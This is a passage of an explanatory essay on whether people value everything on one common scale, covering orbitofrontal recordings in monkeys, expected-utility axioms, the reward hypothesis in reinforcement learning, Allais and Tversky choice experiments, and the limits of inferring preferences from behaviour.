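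Different ways of asking what something is worth also give different answers. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but ask a higher price to sell the second. If people looked up the value of each bet, they should ask more for the one they chose. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct their preferences when asked.

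Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and argue that no universal scale of value exists. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates, one who scores 62 for research and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and another who scores 40 for research and 7 for teaching. The university can compare their research or their teaching, but Walasek and Brown think there is no common scale for weighing a lead of 22 in research against a deficit of 3 in teaching. The university has to pick one standard or find a rule, such as counting how many standards each candidate wins on.

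They also cite evidence that how much people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have available. This is weak evidence on its own, since a pound may matter less to someone who has more money.

The strongest reply is that people and animals often make fine trade-offs. The psychologist Jonathan Baron gives the example of a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, who would accept treatment without hesitation even if it raised her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. Walasek and Brown answer that a simple rule could produce the same choice. But the monkey in the juice example takes A when the alternative is two drops of B, and usually takes B when there are four. A rule such as "take the better juice" or "take the larger amount" can't explain both choices.

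A monkey might still learn a separate habit for every pair of offers, especially since researchers usually train these monkeys for a long time. But fixed habits would not easily explain why the monkeys' choices changed as they tired of one reward. In that experiment at least, they seem to have adjusted how they compared rewards as their needs changed.

### Value, attention or something else?

Even when the brain does compare values, a neuron that seems to track them may be responding to something else. A monkey is likely to pay more attention to a large offer than to a small one, and may move more vigorously to get it. Hayden and Niv point out that attention, plans for action and surprise tend to vary with value. If an experiment uses only three juices, a neuron that just distinguishes between them may happen to respond most to the best one and least to the worst. Hayden and Niv also note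 that most neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex show no relation to value, and that some respond less as value rises.

Similar doubts apply to brain scans. In *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Shapiro and Grafton (2020) scanned 28 people who considered offers of money that came with painful shocks. When an offer appeared, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed its value. When people committed to a choice, activity there followed their confidence, which is high for very bad offers as well as very good ones. Researchers who looked only at good offers could easily mistake confidence for value.

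Hayden and Niv also cite an early experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz. Neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, but strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This looks like a ranking of the rewards on offer, which would show their order but not how much each is worth.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the neurons were adjusting to the range of values on offer. For example, a neuron that fires at most 20 times a second would fire at that rate for 2 drops if 2 drops were the largest offer, but only 4 times a second if the largest offer were 10 drops. An earlier paper, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007), supports their view. It reports that neurons responded to a juice in the same way whichever other juice was offered with it.

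This adjustment would distort choices if the brain compared the firing rates directly. Suppose again that A is worth three times as much as B, and that offers go up to 2 drops of A and 10 of B. The neurons for A and B would fire equally hard for 2 drops of A and 10 of B, although 2 drops of A are worth only 6 drops of B to the monkey. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that changing the ranges did not change monkeys' preferences, so some other part of the process must correct for the ranges. This correction makes the theory consistent with the monkeys' choices, but it means that the firing of these neurons is not itself a common scale, because the brain also has to take account of the range.

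Researchers have also directly changed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. In an interview with Washington University, Sébastien Ballesta explains that his team electrically stimulated this area while a monkey considered one of two offers, which affected only that offer. In a second experiment, stimulation raised the value of both offers but raised one more, and the monkeys chose that one more often. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation could also disrupt the comparison between offers without changing their values.

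These experiments show that activity in the region affects choice. They don't fully rule out attention as the explanation, since a current that made a monkey attend more to one offer might also make the monkey choose it. If offer value cells supply the values, a little extra firing for one juice should tip the choice when two offers are almost equal. But Padoa-Schioppa, one of the theory's main defenders, found in *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* (2013) that it did not.

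Hayden and Niv's most fundamental objection is that researchers infer value from choice, and so can't tell a neuron that tracks value from one that tracks preference. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, from Padoa-Schioppa's group, suggests a way to address this. When monkeys see two offers one after the other, they tend to favour the second. Coming second may raise the value they give an offer, or it may leave that value unchanged and bias how they compare the two. Their choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, but recordings from offer value cells might.

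Hayden and Niv propose another test, in which researchers would show a monkey two signs it has never seen together, each promising 0.1 ml of juice. If neurons represent value, they should respond much as they do to a single sign promising 0.2 ml, but there is no reason to expect this if they only recognise particular signs. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had tried this test.

### Why a common scale is not a root goal

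Even if the defenders are right that the brain values everything on one scale, people could still have many ultimate desires. Similarly, if a shop sells bread for $3 and shoes for $60, a customer can compare their prices, but they are still different goods. She wants the bread to eat and the shoes to walk in, and doesn't buy either for the sake of its price.

The brain also has to keep track of which reward each value belongs to. In *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, Rolls argues that the brain puts rewards on a common scale but does not convert them into a common currency, meaning a single kind of reward that replaces the others. If a thirsty animal values water at 8 and fruit at 5, it has to know that the 8 stands for water in order to head for the river.

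If value itself were the goal, people should be happy to raise it by any means. If a pill could make the nurse value a biscuit as highly as she now values a garden for her children, she could get the same value far more easily by taking the pill and eating a biscuit. But she would probably refuse the pill, because she wants her children to have a garden.

A hedonist could suggest that the common scale measures how much pleasure each option is likely to bring. The recordings don't rule this out, because they show how brain activity relates to choices, not what anyone expects to feel. But some people surveyed by Benjamin and colleagues chose the option they expected to make them less happy, so a scale that matched their choices could not simply measure expected happiness.

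## Whether many goals can be written as one utility function

Someone who believes in a root goal can make one more reply, which doesn't depend on how the brain works. Suppose the nurse wants time with her children and time to sing, each for its own sake. We could score her possible weeks by giving 3 points for every hour with her children and 1 point for every hour of singing. If she always chose the week with the highest score, we could say she has a single goal, which is to get as many points as possible.

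This is as-if maximisation, which may accurately describe some people. But a single function can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences meet certain conditions.

Many goals are easy to write as one utility function when nothing is uncertain. Once the nurse has ranked her options, we can give better options higher numbers, and she will always choose the available option with the highest number. But we can't predict from the ranking alone what she will do when she has to take a chance. If she ranks a day out with her children above singing, and singing above overtime, she might or might not give up a guaranteed afternoon of singing for an even chance of the day out or overtime.

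### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single set of numbers can cover risky choices too. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out their four conditions, or axioms. For the nurse's Sunday, they come to this:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. She never finds them impossible to compare.
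- *Transitivity*: if she prefers the day out to singing, and singing to overtime, she prefers the day out to overtime.
- *Independence*: if she prefers the day out to singing, she also prefers a coin toss between the day out and overtime to a coin toss between singing and overtime. The same is true at any other odds, and with anything else in place of overtime.
- *Continuity*: there is some chance of the day out, with overtime otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as singing for certain.

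According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number such that she always prefers the option with the higher *expected* number. To find the expected number, we multiply each outcome's number by the outcome's probability and add the results.

Suppose we set the utility of overtime at 0 and the day out at 100, and the nurse is indifferent between singing for certain and a 70% chance of the day out with a 30% chance of overtime. Singing must then be worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. We can now predict that she would choose singing over a 60% chance of the day out, which is worth only 60, but would prefer an 80% chance to singing.

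We chose the 0 and the 100 ourselves. If we double every number and add 10, overtime is worth 10, singing 150 and the day out 210, and these numbers fit her choices just as well. The theorem leaves the zero point and the unit open, as with temperature, which we can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit. So we can't meaningfully say that the nurse values the day out twice as much as something worth 50, or that she values it more than a neighbour whose own scale puts it at 40. But we can compare differences on her own scale. The difference between overtime and singing is 70% of the difference between overtime and the day out, wherever we set the zero and whatever unit we use.

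The axioms don't restrict what a person may want, so both someone who wants only pleasure and someone with fifteen ultimate desires can satisfy them.

### Scoring each step

A utility function assigns a score to a whole outcome. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs with rewards, instead scores each step. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, has proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one such reward. He calls this the *reward hypothesis*.

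Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when pursuing a goal can be described as maximizing total reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, records of everything someone observes and does. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, each history has a utility, and we can define a step's reward as the amount it adds to that utility. If a day is worth 12 before dinner and 15 after it, dinner brings a reward of 3. But the reward for the same dinner may depend on everything that came before it, so calculating it could require a perfect memory.

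For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, about time. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between their values by a number γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step. The value of a step followed by a history is then:

value = reward for the step + γ × value of the history

Suppose one evening is worth 10 and another 6, and either would follow a bus ride with a reward of −1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9. With the bus ride included, the first evening is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the second −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. The gap shrinks from 4 to 3.6, but the first evening still has the higher value.

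A taste for variety violates this axiom. A woman may prefer pasta to curry for dinner, but prefer curry if she had pasta for lunch. No γ from 0 to 1 can reverse a preference like this. We can fix the problem by treating her memory of lunch as part of her situation at dinner. Her reward can then depend on the latest step alone.

Such a reward exists if and only if a person's goals satisfy all five axioms. The older theorem is also an "if and only if" result.

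### A goal with a limit on risk

Some goals that are easy to state break the axioms. Suppose a forager wants to gather as much food as possible while keeping her expected risk of injury to 10% or less. She has three options, and she can also toss a coin to choose between two of them:

| Option | Expected food | Expected risk | Within her limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | No |
| B | 4 | 10% | Yes |
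| C | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 2 | 5% | Yes |

She prefers B to A because A is too dangerous. But she prefers the coin toss between A and C to the one between B and C, because both tosses are within her limit and the first brings more food. This violates independence, because combining each option with C reverses her preference.

No utility function can represent her goal. If she prefers B to A, B must have the higher number. But if she prefers the first coin toss, then:

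½ × utility of A + ½ × utility of C > ½ × utility of B + ½ × utility of C

The C terms cancel, so A must have the higher number.

Her goal breaks continuity as well. She prefers B to C and C to A, so continuity requires some mixture of B and A that she finds exactly as good as C. But any chance of A takes her over the limit. Even one chance in a thousand raises the expected risk to 10.01%. She therefore finds every mixture with some chance of A worse than C, and B alone better than C, so no mixture is exactly as good as C. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such limits can break both axioms.

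A defender of the axioms can object that her goal is strange. If the coin lands on A, she faces a 20% risk, and applying her rule again would make her refuse the option she had agreed to accept if the coin chose it. She can follow her plan only by ignoring her limit when she goes out. Someone who budgets her risk over a year might accept this, much as a dieter may accept a large meal on one day if the week's total is right.

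### One reward or several

In 2021 the AI researcher David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued that we can understand natural and artificial intelligence as serving to maximise a single reward, which for a squirrel might be survival time. They said that a single number can represent a weighted combination of goals, and that methods for handling several goals separately solve special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that Silver and his colleagues had this backwards, because a method that can handle any number of rewards can also handle one, but not the reverse. They also pointed out that weighted sums can't represent every reasonable compromise. Suppose one job scores 10 for pay and 0 for time with one's children, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. Many parents would take the third job, but no weights rank it first.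 If pay and time count equally, the totals are 10, 10 and 8, and if either counts for more, the job that scores 10 on it beats the third by a wider margin.

This objection applies to adding up weighted scores, but there are other ways to combine scores into a single number. If we multiply each job's two scores, the jobs get 0, 0 and 16, so the third ranks first.

Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with *lexicographic* orderings, which put one goal strictly before another, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. A parent who would never accept any extra danger to her child, however small, for any amount of convenience has such preferences. They violate continuity, and no utility function can represent them. But few parents are this strict, and most will drive a child to the cinema although the trip is slightly more dangerous than staying at home.

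They also argue that a creature that learns about several rewards separately can adapt at once when its priorities change. The rats that went straight to the salt lever when they first lacked salt seem to have done this. This is a good reason to expect brains to learn about rewards separately, but an observer might still be able to describe the rats' choices with one function that includes their need for salt.

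Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger can't form a single signal, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours. That doesn't seem to follow, since a single number could give a burnt hand a lot of weight now and give hunger more weight as the day goes on. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also reject the single reward, but they accept that having many drives is not enough to rule it out. Keramati and Gutkin's formula, for example, combines any number of bodily needs into one number.

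Hamidi and Deacon's own argument is that bodily needs act more like limits to stay within than quantities to maximise, because a body dies if it gets too hot, too cold or too dry. An animal that gathers food within a "survival budget" of risk has a goal like the forager's, so no single reward can represent that goal. Hamidi and Deacon add that the best plan for such a goal may require chance, such as foraging on half of days, picked at random. A creature that maximises one expected reward never needs to choose at random, because a random choice between two options can't be better than always taking the better one.

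The mathematics is right, but it may not apply to bodies. The forager's goal broke the axioms because her limit applied to an average, whereas bodily limits apply at every moment. Someone whose body temperature was 27°C half the time and 47°C the other half would die, even though her average would be a normal 37°C. We can write such a limit into a utility function by giving death a very low utility. A person with that function could still accept a small risk of death for a large enough benefit, as the roofer did for an extra $1,000 a year.

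How common such exceptions are depends on which goals we count. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied tasks that have several objectives, tasks where the amount of risk matters in itself, and tasks that depend on what *could* happen. They found that a single reward based on the latest step can't express most tasks in each class. But this counts any such task a mathematician can define, and most of those may be nothing like what people want.

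### Allais's lottery tickets

People's actual choices also break the axioms. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of choices that lead many people to violate independence. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave 72 people a version with smaller prizes, in Israeli pounds. At the time, a typical family in Israel had an income of about 3,000 pounds a month. We can picture each option as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

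| Ticket | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–33 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| 34 | 0 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| 35–100 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |

Offered A or B, 82% of people chose B, which pays 2,400 for certain. Offered C or D, 83% chose C. Overall, 61% of people chose both B and C.

Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by the independence axiom they should not affect either choice. On the other 34 tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D, so someone who chooses B should also choose D. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing B implies that 0.34 × the utility of 2,400 is more than 0.33 × the utility of 2,500, and choosing C implies that it is less, so no pair of utilities fits both choices.

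Kahneman and Tversky found a similar pattern with simpler gambles. Of 95 people, 80% preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. But when both probabilities were divided by four, 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky think people give extra weight to certainty.

All of these choices were imaginary, and later experiments have had mixed results. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, report that people showed the usual pattern in only 47% of 81 versions of Allais's problem, showed no clear pattern in 33%, and tended to break the axiom in the opposite direction in 20%. For the simpler gambles, the figures in 143 versions were 59%, 30% and 11%. Large imaginary prizes made the usual pattern more likely.

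These results weaken the claim that people simply prefer certainty. But they don't support the view that people have a fixed utility function, because how an experimenter describes the same chances shouldn't change the choices of someone who has one.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Transitivity seems harder to give up than independence. If someone prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, we can't even rank the options, since *a* would need a higher number than itself. The person might also pay a little each time to swap *c* for *b*, *b* for *a*, and *a* for *c*, ending up with the option they started with but less money.

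Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such preferences. He used five gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize than the one before and a slightly better chance of winning it:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 |

The students saw each prize as a number but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some students to choose between neighbours by the prize, and between *a* and *e* by the chance of winning. He tested 18 Harvard students, picked the eight who seemed to do this, and had them choose between each pair 20 times over five weeks. They played some of their chosen gambles for real money.

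One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but he chose *a* over *e* only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students had preferences that were circular in this way, and for five of them the pattern was statistically significant. Another student said he went for the higher prize between *a* and *b* because the difference between them was small, but for the better chance between *a* and *e* because the difference was big. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

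Because Tversky selected the students, his experiment cannot show how common such preferences are, and it is disputed whether it shows that they occur at all. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalysed his data and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. Someone's preferences might be transitive at every moment but change from one moment to the next. Suppose a diner ranks soup, pasta and curry in that order on a third of days, pasta, curry and soup on another third, and curry, soup and pasta on the rest. On two days out of three she prefers soup to pasta, and the same is true of pasta over curry and curry over soup, so her choices overall look intransitive even though her ranking is transitive every day.

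A changing ranking could explain the choices of Tversky's first student. The circle consists of five preferences: *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *d*, *d* over *e* and *e* over *a*. Any single ranking can agree with at most four of them, so however often his ranking changed, the five percentages should add up to at most 400%, apart from chance variation. His add up to 75 + 85 + 80 + 85 + 85 = 410%. He made only 20 choices for each pair, so chance could easily explain such a small excess.

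Newer evidence suggests that some circles are real. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) tests this with data on how long people take to choose. People choose slowly when they are almost indifferent, which is also when a passing whim can most easily change their choice. If whims caused the circles, most circles should include at least one slow choice. In two earlier experiments with repeated gambles, people chose in a circle in 21% and 15% of the cases where they could have. Every choice was fast in 54% of the circles in the first experiment and 90% in the second. The researchers then used a stricter test and still found circles that no mixture of transitive preferences and random error could explain. The most common kind resembled Tversky's, in which people accept a series of small trades that they would reject if they saw them all at once.

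### Are these choices mistakes?

The American statistician Leonard Savage violated his own theory of rational choice when he first saw Allais's problem. According to Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, he then convinced himself that he had made an error. If everyone would do the same, his axioms might describe what people really want, even though their choices would sometimes fail to match it. Bowling and colleagues reply similarly to the evidence of human irrationality, distinguishing between having a goal and how a person behaves in pursuing it.

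Some people respond as Savage did. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to follow, let them choose between lotteries, and then pointed out any choices that conflicted with those axioms. Many wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to do so.

Others stand by their choices. In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, researchers gave 147 people problems like Allais's with real money at stake. Under Savage's axiom, which is close to independence, tickets that pay the same under both options should not affect the choice. Participants read arguments for the choice they had not made and then chose again, but violations persisted. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports an experiment with a modified version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's method. The share of participants who endorsed an axiom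 at the start ranged from about 40% to over 80%, depending on the axiom. About 25% of participants made choices that clearly broke an axiom, and nearly 70% of these violations were intentional.

So it is reasonable to call the departures mistakes in some people's case, but not in everyone's. Doing so also changes the claim, because the utility function would then describe what a person would choose after careful thought, not what they actually choose. For someone who still prefers B and C after hearing the arguments, it would describe neither.

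### Describing the outcomes more finely

Another defense of the axioms is that experimenters describe the outcomes too coarsely. A reader who had made the usual choices in Allais's problem commented on *the noble savage* (2010), a post about the problem on the blog The Big Questions. He felt he couldn't live with himself if he gave up a guaranteed prize and then won nothing, but if his chances had been poor anyway, he would blame bad luck. For him, winning nothing was worse under A than under C.

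We can put numbers on this. Let 2,500 pounds be worth 25, 2,400 worth 24 and nothing worth 0, but let nothing be worth −10 to someone who gave up a certain prize. Then:

- A: 0.33 × 25 + 0.66 × 24 + 0.01 × (−10) = 23.99
- B: 24
- C: 0.33 × 25 = 8.25
- D: 0.34 × 24 = 8.16

He now maximises expected utility by choosing B and C, and the contradiction has gone.

An experimenter could test this explanation by promising to tell people which ticket came up. Someone who chose C and drew ticket 34 would then know that D would have paid him 2,400, and he might regret his choice just as much as if he had chosen A and won nothing. If winning nothing is worth −10 to him in that case too, C is worth only 8.15 and he should choose D instead. If people still chose C, regret of this kind would not be the explanation.

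Without such tests, the method can fit any behaviour. Tversky's student seems to prefer *a* to *b* and *e* to *a*. But we could count "*a* when I could have had *b*" and "*a* when I could have had *e*" as different outcomes. If we describe every outcome together with the options that the person turned down, no outcome ever appears in two different choices, so nobody's preferences can form a cycle. We could even give a utility of 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else. Everyone would then maximise their utility perfectly, including a sleepwalker. But we can't know this utility function until the person has acted, so it can't predict anything.

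### Telling goals from mistakes

If people have goals and also make mistakes, we need a way to tell which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't do it. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores her possible actions, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. Suppose a woman always chooses soup over cake. Here are two explanations:

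- She scores soup 1 and cake 0, and always picks the higher score.
- She scores soup −1 and cake 0, and always picks the lower score.

In the first case she likes soup and chooses what she likes, while in the second she dislikes soup and always chooses what she likes least. Both explanations predict that she will order soup, and watching her in a thousand other restaurants wouldn't show which is right, because reversing both the scores and the method always leaves the choice unchanged.

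Armstrong and Mindermann show that *any* reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour directly. Someone who wants nothing and acts entirely from habit would be an example.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the reward function and the planner. A realistic account of a smoker might say that he wants to be healthy, but underestimates distant risks and gives in when he is tired. That account needs a longer program than "He wants to do whatever he does, and he does it", which needs only a description of his behaviour, something every explanation has to include in some form. Adding a couple of minus signs to the realistic account also turns it into its opposite,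 in which he wants to be ill but is bad at achieving it. Someone could invent a programming language in which the realistic account was very short, but the argument holds for any language that we would normally consider reasonable.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two, calls such explanations "prediction-identical". They all give the same prediction about whether the smoker will light up tomorrow. But the choice between them matters to a friend who wants to help him, because on one account she should hide his cigarettes and on another she should buy him more.

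In practice, people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions they didn't get from watching behaviour. For instance, we might assume that what a smoker says when he is calm and rested is a good guide to what he wants. The assumption is sensible, but someone who didn't already accept it couldn't learn it by watching him smoke.

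The result also limits what people's behavior can prove about their root goals. A hedonist can say that the people who chose the money over more sleep wanted only happiness and pursued it badly. With a suitable planner, we could equally say that they wanted only to collect spoons and pursued that badly. To support hedonism, the hedonist needs other evidence that the choice was a mistake, such as people choosing differently once they know how each job will make them feel.

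### What a utility function leaves out

When a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, her utility function summarizes how she ranks outcomes and how much risk she will take to get the better ones. We can also use it to predict choices she has never faced, such as what the nurse would do on Sunday at any odds, given the three numbers for her outcomes.

The utility function doesn't explain why she ranks the outcomes as she does. The theorem derives the numbers from her preferences, so the day out scores 100 because she prefers it to singing and overtime. If she comes to love singing more, the numbers will change as a result.

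It also doesn't show which of her desires are ultimate. Suppose a second nurse has made all the same choices but wants only peace of mind, which she has had whenever her children were doing well. A function that scores outcomes by how the children are doing fits both women's choices equally well, although one has an ultimate desire for her children's good and the other is an egoist. We might tell them apart by offering each a pill that would give her peace of mind even if her children were miserable, but we couldn't predict from the function which of them would accept it.
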